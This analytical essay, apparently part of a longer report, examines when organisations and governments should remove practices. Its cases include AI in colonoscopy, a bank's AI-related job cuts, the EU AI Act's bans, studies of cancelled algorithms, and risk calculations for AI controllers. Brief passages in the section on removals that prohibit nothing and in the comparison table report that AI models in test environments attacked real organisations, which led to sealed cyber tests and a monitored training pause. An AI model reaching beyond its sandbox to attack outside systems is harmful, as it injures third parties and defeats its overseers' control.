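The benefit is smaller for doctors who are already good. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with highly experienced doctors, found no benefit. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, another randomised trial, most of the extra lesions found were tiny. No trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancers or deaths, as *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes.

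A rough calculation shows why this evidence doesn't support removing the AI. Suppose it adds a percentage points to detection when it is on, and lost skill subtracts b points when it is off. If q is the share of colonoscopies without AI, then using it raises average detection as long as

q < a / (a + b)

With the American gain of 4 points and the Polish loss of 6, the AI is worth having unless it is off for more than 40% of colonoscopies, and few hospitals would have it off that often. The calculation treats all adenomas as equally important and uses figures from two different countries, but the margin is wide. It also covers only failures that doctors notice. If an update made the software miss a certain kind of growth, doctors who had stopped searching for themselves would miss it too.

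In a letter about the Polish study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals keep using the AI and schedule regular practice without it. They argue that doctors who stop practising one task can pay more attention to others, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the AI fails. They also recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately.

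The Polish centres, however, already had regular days without AI. After AI was introduced, doctors did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, and their detection fell anyway. If AI caused that fall, switching it off now and then is not enough to keep the skill. Separate measurement is the more useful half of the proposal, because a hospital could use it to find out whether its doctors are losing skill. Doctors who are could then work without AI for longer periods, with a colleague checking what they miss.

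### A bank that took back its job cuts

An organisation that dismisses staff because of AI loses both their spare time and their skill. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told 45 customer-service employees that it no longer needed their jobs, after an AI voice assistant started answering calls. The bank said the assistant had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, admitted it had not considered everything relevant, and offered the 45 employees the choice of staying.

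Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week seems too small to explain cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, those calls are about 333 hours of work, enough for nine or ten people. To replace 45 people, the assistant would have had to take over much longer calls, or other work as well.

One small case can't show how often this happens. The bank's mistake was about staffing, so it isn't evidence that the voice assistant worked badly. The overtime suggests the team had little slack left. The bank reversed its decision quickly because only a few weeks had passed and it could ask the same people to stay. A hospital that let its experienced endoscopists go would need years to train new ones.

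### What slack costs

Spare reviewing time helps a company recover faster from a surge in work, although it can look like waste because the company pays for it every year and may never need it. Suppose a payments company has ten code reviewers. Each can review ten changes a day, and 95 changes arrive on a normal day. Then somebody discovers a security flaw in a component that the company uses everywhere, and 300 extra changes arrive at once. The ten reviewers can handle only five more changes than usual each day, so they need 60 days to catch up. With two more reviewers, the company could handle 25 more a day and catch up in 12 days, which is five times as fast with a fifth more staff.

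If a reviewer costs $150,000 a year, the two extra reviewers cost $300,000 a year. If each day of backlog costs the company $100,000, they save the company $4.8 million whenever such a flood occurs. They are worth their pay if that happens more often than once every 16 years. If it happens once every ten years, they save an average of $480,000 a year.

A manager may still cut them. With a 10% chance of a flood each year, the chance of five years without one is 59%. A manager who leaves after those five years has saved $1.5 million and looks efficient, and a successor has to deal with the flood.

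Spare reviewers can still be a waste of money if enough of the work can wait. The ten reviewers could handle the 300 urgent changes first, in three days, and leave the ordinary ones for later. The backlog would still last 60 days, but it would then consist of new features and minor improvements. If each day of that backlog costs only $5,000, the two extra reviewers save $240,000 per flood, and the company would need more than one flood a year to justify them. A software company usually has plenty of work that can wait, unless it has promised to double its output, whereas an air traffic controller has very little.

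Spare reviewers can use quiet periods to delete unused programs, such as Power Peg, or to practise reviewing without AI. Their time stays spare only if they can drop this work as soon as many reviews arrive at once, so their managers shouldn't give it deadlines.

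## Is removing a practice different from regulating it? The EU AI Act

A government that wants to end a practice usually has to ban it, and critics can object that a ban is just strict regulation. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a good test of that objection because it bans some practices and regulates others. Article 5 contains a short list of banned practices. The rules for "high-risk" systems let companies continue a practice if they fulfil duties such as managing risks, keeping documentation and providing for human oversight.

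### One technology under both kinds of rule

The EU AI Act bans some uses of software that infers people's emotions, for instance from their faces or voices, and regulates the rest. Article 5 bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Everywhere else it counts as high-risk. For example, a shop that buys a camera meant to detect irritation may not use it to judge its cashiers' moods. The shop may use the camera on customers if it tells them and, once the high-risk duties apply, if the manufacturer has met those duties.

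One of these duties is in Article 11, under which the manufacturer must write technical documentation that shows the camera meets the Act's requirements and is clear enough for an authority to check. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, lets smaller companies use a simplified form, which official assessors must accept.

The documentation might reveal that the camera mistakes tiredness for anger in one face out of five, and the manufacturer might then improve it. But nobody has to show that a shop needs to know its customers' moods. The ban already rules out reading the cashiers' moods, however accurate the camera is.

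### Quick bans and late duties

The eight original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, six months after the Act came into force, but the rules for enforcing them came later. The European Commission's first yearly review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), gives 2 August 2026 as the date the enforcement rules would start to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025. The two dates probably refer to different parts of the Act, since its rules on fines took effect a year before its rules on market surveillance.

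Few national authorities were ready in any case. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, seven months after the deadline for naming them.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. EU legislators explained that the technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up authorities, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Even after those dates, a company may generally keep selling a type of system already on the market if its design stays the same.

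The Omnibus also added a ninth ban, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X over such images made with its Grok tool. It had to use a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In a May review, the Commission concluded that none of the existing AI Act bans clearly covered these systems. Legislators adopted the new ban on 8 July, and it took effect on 2 December.

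A ban can start sooner than the duties for high-risk systems because a company can stop selling an app without waiting for a technical standard, but it can't show that it meets a standard that doesn't exist yet. The comparison somewhat favors bans, though, because legislators probably chose to ban practices that few large companies depended on, while the high-risk rules cover hiring, credit, education and much else.

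Although Article 5 took effect early, no authority appears to have published a decision enforcing it by early December 2026. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for the Act, first used its formal powers on 29 August, when it requested information from developers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests concerned safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

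The threat of a fine may still have persuaded companies to stop. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the fine for breaking a ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for failing to mark AI-generated content. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fines would be €70 million and €30 million. But nobody has measured how many companies gave up a banned practice, or how many had ever used one.

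### Rights, not fragility

The banned practices have little in common with the fragilizing ones in power grids, trading and launch decisions. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices*, explains that the bans cover uses of AI that necessarily endanger fundamental rights and EU values. When the Commission considers a new ban, it likewise requires that the practice undermine those rights or values and that other EU law leave a gap.

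One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the danger well enough, and put the idea on a list for monitoring. The Act classifies AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure as high-risk, so it is allowed subject to legal duties. The Act also imposes duties, rather than a ban, on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who must address large-scale dangers including cyberattacks and loss of control.

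The Commission's method can also easily miss rare disasters. It reviewed 3,791 reported incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, most of which it found through press coverage, and set aside reports of purely hypothetical risks. This works well for harms that occur every week, such as fake nude images. But it would give little weight to a link between AI and a power grid if that link had caused no trouble so far, even if it could one day black out a region.

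The ninth ban would still do well on three of the four questions in the test for fragilizing practices. A victim cannot take back an image once others have copied it, people remember life before these apps, and honest users lose little without them. The first question, whether harm grows faster than load, has no clear answer here.

### Taleb on penalties and bans

Taleb would probably object to much of the Act. In his letter to Stewart Brand, he describes himself as a localist who fears a centralised state, and he proposes replacing regulation in general with penalties for people who put others at risk. He makes an exception for systemic harm where legal liability is hard to trace, particularly harm that may appear only centuries later, because the state may have to ban the source.

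A small calculation shows why he needs the exception. Suppose a company gains G from a risky practice, and the chance that it ever has to pay for the damage is p. A penalty F deters it only if

F > G / p

If the gain is €2 million and the chance is one in ten, the penalty must exceed €20 million. A company worth €5 million cannot pay that much. The most it can expect to lose is €500,000, so the practice remains profitable. When nobody can trace the harm, p is close to zero and no penalty is large enough. For example, if ten firms' trading programs all sell at once and cause a crash, a court may be unable to decide which firm should pay.

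The EU enforces its bans with fines, so a ban is also a kind of penalty. But Taleb's penalties come after the damage, while an authority can punish a banned practice before it has hurt anyone. The authority can also order the company to stop, which works even if the company has no money.

By Taleb's standard, several of the EU's bans have the wrong targets. An employer who uses software to read cashiers' moods harms a limited number of people, and it is clear whom to sue. The Act only imposes duties where the dangers are more systemic, such as failures in critical infrastructure. But a cashier who loses a promotion may never learn that software judged her mood, so even local harm can be hard to trace. This is a good reason for a ban, and Taleb's letter doesn't consider it.

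### Proof, supervision and expertise

Taleb wants whoever introduces something new to prove that its errors will not spread. Under the EU AI Act, who must prove what depends on how legislators wrote the rule, and a duty can demand more proof from a company than a ban does. The high-risk rules require the manufacturer to demonstrate that it complies. The bans on manipulating people and on exploiting their vulnerabilities apply only to systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and the authority has to establish this. The ban on emotion recognition has no such condition, so an employer cannot escape it by arguing that the software is harmless.

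People who want a new ban also have to provide evidence. Several respondents to a public consultation asked the Commission to ban emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission refused for the time being, because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. Nobody could have had that evidence, because those rules had not started to apply. Taleb would have asked the sellers to show that the software was safe to use on migrants.

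A ban should leave an authority with less to supervise. Inspectors may have to examine a high-risk camera's documentation, check later changes to its design and follow up problems after the sale, but for a banned camera they only have to establish that a shop is using it on its staff.

The authorities also have to find the shop. Companies must enter many high-risk systems in an EU database, but no company will register a practice it knows to be illegal, so the authorities depend on people to report it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two channels to the AI Office. Anyone can complain about a system the office supervises but must give their name, while employees and contractors with inside knowledge can report anonymously.

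The expertise inspectors need varies even within one ban. They need almost none for the American ban on placeholder quotes, which a computer can enforce. They can about as easily recognise an app advertised for undressing people in photographs, which the ninth ban covers because of its intended purpose.

A general image generator is harder to judge. It falls under the ban if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make the forbidden images without significant technical changes. The Omnibus lists measures a company could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. An inspector has to compare the company's measures with the best available methods and judge whether they work. That takes at least as much expertise as checking a high-risk system, so the Omnibus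 calls for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge.

So the same ban removes the undressing app and requires the image generator to have safeguards. California's law on dismissals has a similar weakness, since adding a reviewer can be enough to comply.

### How a short ban grows long

The eight original bans fit into a table of about two pages in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines have 135 numbered pages (heise online's *AI Act in practice* gives 140, probably because it includes the cover and table of contents). The first 17 or so pages are general, and the rest deal with the individual bans. The page counts below are approximate.

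| Ban | Exception or condition | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases | No exception | 3 |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, beliefs or sexual orientation | Allowed for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data | 5 |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons | 10 |
| Predicting from someone's personality or profile alone whether they will commit a crime | Allowed in support of a human assessment based on facts | 13 |
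| Social scoring | Applies if the resulting treatment is disproportionate, unjustified or based on unrelated data | 14 |
| Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities (two bans) | Apply if significant harm results or is likely | 32 |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Allowed for finding certain victims and suspects and preventing certain threats | 40 |

The ban on live identification is the longest because its exceptions need their own rules. Before using live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child, for example, the police need a national law that allows it, an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights, and normally permission from a judge or an independent authority. They must also register the system and report each use. In these cases the Act regulates the practice instead of removing it, much as it does with high-risk systems.

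Even a ban without exceptions can need a long explanation. The bans on manipulation and exploitation have no exceptions in the table, but someone has to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation and how much harm is significant. Even with 32 pages on the subject, authorities must judge each case separately, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The ban on collecting facial images takes up only three pages because it covers one recognisable activity and allows no exceptions. Inspectors still have to decide what counts as indiscriminate collection, but they don't have to weigh a company's reasons or safeguards.

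A ban is therefore a form of strict regulation in law, and often in practice. A ban with many exceptions works like a permit system, and one that companies can satisfy with safeguards works like a duty to have those safeguards. But a ban that covers a recognisable activity and has no exceptions is different, because fewer safeguards have to keep working afterwards. A database that nobody has built needs no filter, reviewer or up-to-date documentation to stay harmless, although an authority must still watch for anyone building one.

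### Removals that prohibit nothing

Some removals avoid the objection because they don't forbid anything. The simplest is to stop subsidizing a practice. Suppose a water company could buy an AI controller for €500,000 and expects it to save €350,000. The company doesn't buy it, because it would lose €150,000. If the government then offers a grant for 60% of the price, the company pays only €200,000 and gains €150,000. When the government withdraws the grant, other companies in this position won't buy the controller, and officials don't have to define AI or inspect pumping stations to get that result.

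Companies that expect to save €600,000 will still buy the controller after the grant ends. This is an advantage if they bear the risk themselves, because the practice survives where it is most useful. If their customers bear the risk, the savings are a poor measure of whether the controller is worth having. Controllers that are already installed will also stay in place.

Taleb's letter blames farm subsidies for the spread of corn syrup, and he objects to large companies powerful enough to obtain state support. The EU both regulates and promotes AI. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* places the law in a wider package that includes programmes to strengthen AI uptake and investment. Ending these broad programmes would also end useful projects. The EU could instead refuse to fund particular uses, such as AI that directly operates power grid equipment.

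A government can also repeal a requirement to adopt something. If a health ministry requires every hospital to use the same diagnostic model, a fault in the model affects them all. If the ministry drops the requirement, hospitals can choose different models or none, and those with too few doctors to check the output can wait. In 2010, American exchanges could have repealed the duty that had led to placeholder quotes, but they tightened it instead.

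Repealing a liability shield, a law that protects a company from lawsuits, comes closest to Taleb's preference for penalties. Suppose a state has barred injured patients from suing suppliers of AI medical software. After the repeal, a supplier can still sell the software but may have to pay for its mistakes. It might therefore withdraw the product from hospitals that cannot check its output, without any official telling it to. The repeal has less effect when patients cannot show that the software caused the injury, or when the supplier is too small to pay, for the reasons in the calculation above.

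An owner can also disconnect its own system. Before its models attacked real organisations, Anthropic could have cut its test environments off from the internet in a day, without needing a legal definition of a sandbox. If the cut goes too far, an owner can reconnect part of the system, whereas a government would have to amend a law.

An owner can cut a connection only if it knows the connection exists, and OpenAI's experience with its package service shows that an owner may not know. An owner that profits from a connection while strangers bear most of the risk also has little reason to cut it, and in that case a government still needs penalties or a ban.

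## When a removal can be carried out and made to last

Knight Capital could have deleted Power Peg, its unused trading code, without anyone's permission, whereas the rule that pilots follow TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, works only if crews everywhere follow it. The table compares ten practices by who can end them, what those people would give up and whether the practice came back. The entries on verification are judgements.

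| Practice | Who can end it | How many must agree | Can others verify it? | What they give up | What replaces it | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | A nuclear state's leaders | One state, for its own missiles | No | Firing silo missiles before impact | Retaliation from submarines | Not ended in the US or Russia |
| Claude in autonomous weapons | Anthropic or the Pentagon | Either one | Barely | Sales, and perhaps a military advantage | Other suppliers' models | Unknown |
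| Debts based only on averaged income | Australian government | One government, under pressure from courts | Yes, from debt letters | Revenue, much of it never owed | Other evidence of income | No known return |
| Following a controller against TCAS | ICAO and national regulators | Nearly all states | Yes, from flight recorders | A choice lasting under a minute | The TCAS instruction | No known return |
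| Placeholder share quotes | SEC | One regulator | Yes, automatically | Almost nothing | Quotes near the best price | No known return |
| Power Peg | Knight Capital | One company | Only by inspecting its servers | Almost nothing | A new program | Yes, on one server |
| Remote switching in Ukraine after the 2015 attack | Power companies | Each for its own grid | Partly | Speed and crews' time | Switching by hand | Temporary from the start |
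| Internet access in cyber tests | Anthropic and AISI | Each for its own tests | Only with inside access | Some realism | Sealed tests | Only as an exception |
| Training OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI | One company | Partly | Training time | Tighter limits and monitoring | Yes, after 11 days |
| Undressing apps in the EU | EU legislators | Parliament and most member states | Yes, if advertised as such | Very little | Nothing | Too early to tell |

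In the three cases where the removed practice is not known to have returned, outsiders can detect a violation, and a replacement was ready. The value of what was removed varied much more. Placeholder quotes were worth almost nothing to anyone, while the Australian government lost a source of income and gave it up only after people went to court.

The number of parties seems to matter less than whether any of them gains by breaking the rule. Nearly every country had to accept the TCAS rule, but a crew that ignores TCAS while the other crew obeys it endangers its own aircraft. By contrast, a company that keeps training while its rivals pause gets ahead of them. Power Peg had a single owner with nothing to gain from keeping it, but it still came back because nobody checked that it had been deleted.

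Ten cases are too few to establish a rule, and most of them drew attention because something had gone wrong. Researchers have studied larger collections, but these have the same bias.

### What studies of cancelled systems found

The Data Justice Lab study *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. The researchers asked experts in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America for examples, and searched news reports and official documents. They then studied 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

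Governments cancelled 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition by police forces that may never have used it. So the study covers at most 43 systems that a government is known to have started work on, and 31 of those (72%) were already in use.

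The most common reason for cancellation, in 31 cases, was that an agency doubted the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26 cases, investigative reporting in 24 and legal action in 19. Most cases had several causes. Cancellation of a system already in use usually followed critical reporting, a government review or a legal challenge.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, using public sources to build a timeline for each. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, most of them by choice. When campaigners had to rely on courts or regulators to enforce existing law, the decision took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, after an algorithm cut people's home care, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to get a settlement. New laws that explicitly banned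 a type of algorithm took far less time.

Johnson and colleagues picked cases that had enough public documentation and counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it, so their results don't show that 60% of such campaigns succeed. They also found that publicity speeds up abandonment, but well-publicised cases provide little evidence of what happens without publicity.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) measured how much public cases can mislead about why AI systems are abandoned. They found 91 abandoned systems in a database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, then surveyed 28 people who work on AI. The respondents described 12 systems their organisations had abandoned and five they thought should have been. Ethical concerns were a factor in 81 of the 91 public cases but only three of the 17 survey cases. Shortages of money, computing power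 or expertise were a factor in four of the public cases and nine of the survey cases.

The survey is small and its participants volunteered, so the exact shares are unreliable, but the contrast is large enough to take seriously. Most organisations probably drop AI systems for mundane reasons that newspapers rarely report. For example, Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed* that the hospital system Nebraska Medicine shelved an AI tool for its cancer registry because the tool's accuracy never exceeded about 80%. Someone who wants a company to end a practice may therefore be more persuasive if they point to its running costs than if they raise ethical objections.

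### How removed systems survive

Chappidi and Singh think an abandoned system is likely to return. They excluded many apparent cases of abandonment because the owner had only changed a feature, paused or moved. Uber, for instance, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Several people in the survey expected their organisations to try again when they had more time or staff.

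A product can also stay in use after one customer drops it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. The company still had contracts with other cities, and in 2023 another police technology company bought some of its intellectual property.

Decisions made by software usually stay in effect after the software is removed. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners did not reconsider them. The British exam boards were an exception. After protests in 2020, they withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead.

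Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls such remains "debris" and counts lost skills, altered routines and false records among them. His best evidence is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, when the algorithm was no longer in use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. His other main example, a hiring tool that Amazon dropped, is much weaker, and he admits that nobody has documented any lasting effect on Amazon's recruitment.

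He proposes that before organisations shut down a system, they preserve a record of the decisions it influenced. This is sensible, because a company that deletes the system and its logs together cannot find the people the system harmed. The record would also help stop a wrong risk score from passing into the next system as fact.

### Losing ground to rivals

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it feared losing ground to rivals. The same fear can keep two companies following a practice that neither wants.

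Suppose that a company using a risky practice gains €3 million at its rival's expense if the rival does not use it, and that each company's use costs both of them €2 million in accidents and lost public trust. (The figures are invented.)

| | Rival uses it | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses it | Company loses €4 million | Company gains €1 million |
| Company stops | Company loses €5 million | Company loses nothing |

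Each company is €1 million better off using the practice, whatever its rival does. Both therefore keep using it and lose €4 million each, although neither would lose anything if both stopped. A penalty of more than €1 million for using the practice would change both decisions, if it applied to both companies and someone could detect violations.

A company can sensibly stop alone if using the practice costs it more than the €3 million the advantage is worth. This is more likely when the removal is narrow, like cutting a test environment off from the internet. Sometimes there is no advantage to lose. Rambler's *Google DeepMind отказался от ИИ при обработке резюме соискателей*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes how Google DeepMind stopped using AI to screen job applications because it rejected almost everyone, including valuable specialists. Google still sells such tools to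 other employers.

States have the same problem, but no authority can fine them, and some promises, such as one to end launch on warning, are almost impossible to verify. Fear of rivals is therefore a strong objection to stopping alone when the practice gives a large advantage and cheating is easy to hide. The objection is weak when the advantage is small, so governments should not accept it for every practice.

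### Worse substitutes

People who lose a tool may replace it with something more dangerous. Suppose 200 lawyers at a firm use an approved AI assistant that leaks 20 confidential documents a year. When the firm removes it, some lawyers switch to free chatbots on private accounts, which leak four times as many documents per user. Leaks fall to 16 a year if 40 lawyers switch, but rise to 40 if 100 do.

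In general, removal reduces harm only if

share of users who switch < harm per user of the old tool / harm per user of the substitute

Here the limit is a quarter of the lawyers. Before taking the old tool away, the firm could also give them one that cannot send documents outside the building. That would probably achieve more than a stricter ban, because the lawyers still have the work that made them want an assistant.

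When an organisation drops a system for lack of money, the substitute is often poor. New Zealand officials paused a planned information system for family violence cases in December 2025 because they could not find a sustainable way to fund and run it. According to the Otago Daily Times article *Government shelves proposed system to 'transform' responses to family violence*, they considered an Excel form as the only free option, and warned that agencies would still lack a shared view of the information they need. The system had never been in use and the article does not describe it as AI, but a hospital or welfare office that drops an AI tool to save money can also end up with a poor substitute.

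### Systems that people depend on

A system gets harder to abandon as other work comes to rely on it. Johnson and colleagues found that owners could drop a stand-alone chatbot much more easily than an algorithm built into an official process. When a court in Arkansas ruled against an algorithm that set people's hours of home care, officials had to rush to replace it, for instance by training people to assess patients.

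A case from before modern AI shows how the dependence can stay hidden. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees that had used software for over ten years to calculate how its equipment and other fixed assets lost value. In 2015 the company replaced this software with a general accounting system that left most of the calculations to people with spreadsheets. The accountants then found they had forgotten part of how to do the calculations, and they worried about making mistakes.

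Only a few of the 16 people interviewed worked on these accounts, so the case can't show how common the problem is. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* describes related research with a worse outcome, where accountants could not do the task without the software and clients suffered as a result. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) adds that workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss of skill while the automation runs.

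Dependence on an AI system is a reason to prepare its removal carefully, but a poor reason to delay it indefinitely, because people's skills for working without it keep fading. *Statement 40*, an Australian government standard from the Digital Transformation Agency, tells agencies to analyse the impact of switching off an AI system to identify its dependencies and any alternatives they need. They would do better to start this analysis before adopting the system, while the people who know the old method still work there.

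An AI tool is easiest to remove during a pilot. The German state of Baden-Württemberg had outside experts review crime-prediction software it was testing, and their findings contributed to the state's decision to drop it. Nebraska Medicine also abandoned its registry tool during a pilot.

### Purposes nobody wrote down

In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton argued that the reformer must first find out why somebody put it there, since it may keep in a bull that is asleep at the other end of the field.

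The advice applies to additions too, since a company that replaces staff with software may be removing a fence. But it also gives people who want to keep an AI system a real argument. For example, engineers may now use the system's alerts to find leaks, although the company bought it to save electricity.

Finding a practice's purpose is usually easier when the practice is recent, since the people who introduced it can still explain why they did. The search can go on indefinitely if opponents of the removal decide when it is complete. An organisation can set a deadline, ask everyone who uses the system what they use it for, and test whether anything was missed. If the system could cause an irreversible disaster, the organisation should disconnect it before searching, unless disconnecting it could also cause a disaster.

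The hardest cases are practices that prevent deaths, because incident reports record the people a system harmed but not the people it saved. Nobody can name the passengers whom TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, has saved. Suppose a hospital alarm contributes to three deaths a year through false warnings and prevents ten others. A reviewer who reads only the incident reports will recommend removing the alarm, which would result in seven more deaths a year.

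Repair may be the better choice for such a system. Epic, which supplies software to hospitals, sold several hundred of them a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Johnson and colleagues describe how, after independent investigations found serious flaws, Epic rebuilt the model and advised each hospital to train it on its own patients' data. To find out whether the new version saves more lives than having no model, a hospital could compare wards with and without it.

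### Testing a removal before making it permanent

A trial disconnection switches a system off for a short time while keeping it ready to restart. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial in effect ended with one. Such a disconnection is good at revealing everyday dependencies but is likely to miss rare ones. If a system matters on only one random day a year, a 30-day disconnection has about an 8% chance of including that day.

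A timed drill can simulate the rare day. Suppose a water company uses AI to run the pumps that fill a hilltop tank. If the pumps stop, the tank lasts six hours at normal demand and three hours in a heatwave. The company tells a crew without warning that the AI has failed, and measures how long they take to get the pumps going by hand. If they take four hours, the tank would last long enough on an ordinary day but run dry in a heatwave, so the company needs a faster crew or a bigger tank before it removes the AI.

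The company could next withdraw the AI in stages, disconnecting it at one of the 20 pumping stations, then at five and then at all of them, with at least one summer for each stage. It should choose the early stations at random, because it would learn little about the others from the easiest ones. It should also compare them with the remaining stations in the same summer, because a change in the weather from one summer to the next could look like an effect of the removal.

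Before starting, the company should also state what would make it reverse the removal. It might reconnect a station if the tank falls below 30% twice in a month and the crew cannot find another cause. Without such a condition, supporters of the AI can treat any small problem as proof that the removal failed, and opponents can explain away a large one. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations set out in advance when they would reconsider an abandoned system.

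Someone who doesn't gain from the answer needs to judge whether the condition has been met. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training in October 2026, although two outside organisations had not verified its repairs. If it had promised in September to wait for their verification, outsiders could at least have checked whether it kept the promise.

Some removals are too dangerous to try on real people. An airline can switch off TCAS in a simulator, but should not do so on passenger flights. A nuclear state could rehearse waiting out an attack to learn whether its leaders could still reach the submarines afterwards.

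### A certain benefit against a rare disaster

Trials help assess harms that appear within months, but assessing a disaster that might happen once in centuries requires a calculation, and the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows.

Suppose a chemical company saves €2 million a year by letting an AI controller adjust the valves in a plant. A severe accident caused by the controller would cost €1 billion, including the harm to people who live nearby. The company could keep the controller but install hard-wired limits on the valves, which would cost €300,000 a year and prevent nine out of ten such accidents. The table gives the average yearly result in millions of euros, compared with a plant that has no AI controller.

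| Yearly chance of an accident | Keep as it is | Keep with limits | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | +1.9 | +1.69 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | +1 | +1.6 | 0 |
| 1 in 500 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | −8 | +0.7 | 0 |
| 1 in 50 | −18 | −0.3 | 0 |

If removal and no change are the only options, removing the controller is best when the chance exceeds one in 500. If the limits are also available, they are best between about one in 3,000 and one in 59, and removal is best only above that range. The zeros assume that the plant is no more dangerous without the controller than it was before. If the controller prevents tired operators from causing the same accident once in 2,000 years, removing it costs an average of €500,000 a year.

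The plant's own record is too short to determine which row is right. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of an accident is below one in 500, the company would need about 1,500 accident-free years, or ten at each of 150 similar plants. If those plants all run the same software, they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

The company's engineers may disagree about the probability. Suppose a manager thinks it is either one in 10,000 or one in 100. If she gives the higher figure more than about a 19% chance of being right, removing the controller is better on average than keeping it as it is. An engineer who wants to keep it therefore has to show that the higher figure is very unlikely, not just less plausible than the lower one.

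If the company is worth only €50 million, it can lose no more than that, so it has no financial reason to remove the controller in any row of the table. It gains from installing the limits only if the yearly chance of an accident exceeds about one in 150, although the limits are worth installing for everyone combined once that chance reaches one in 3,000.
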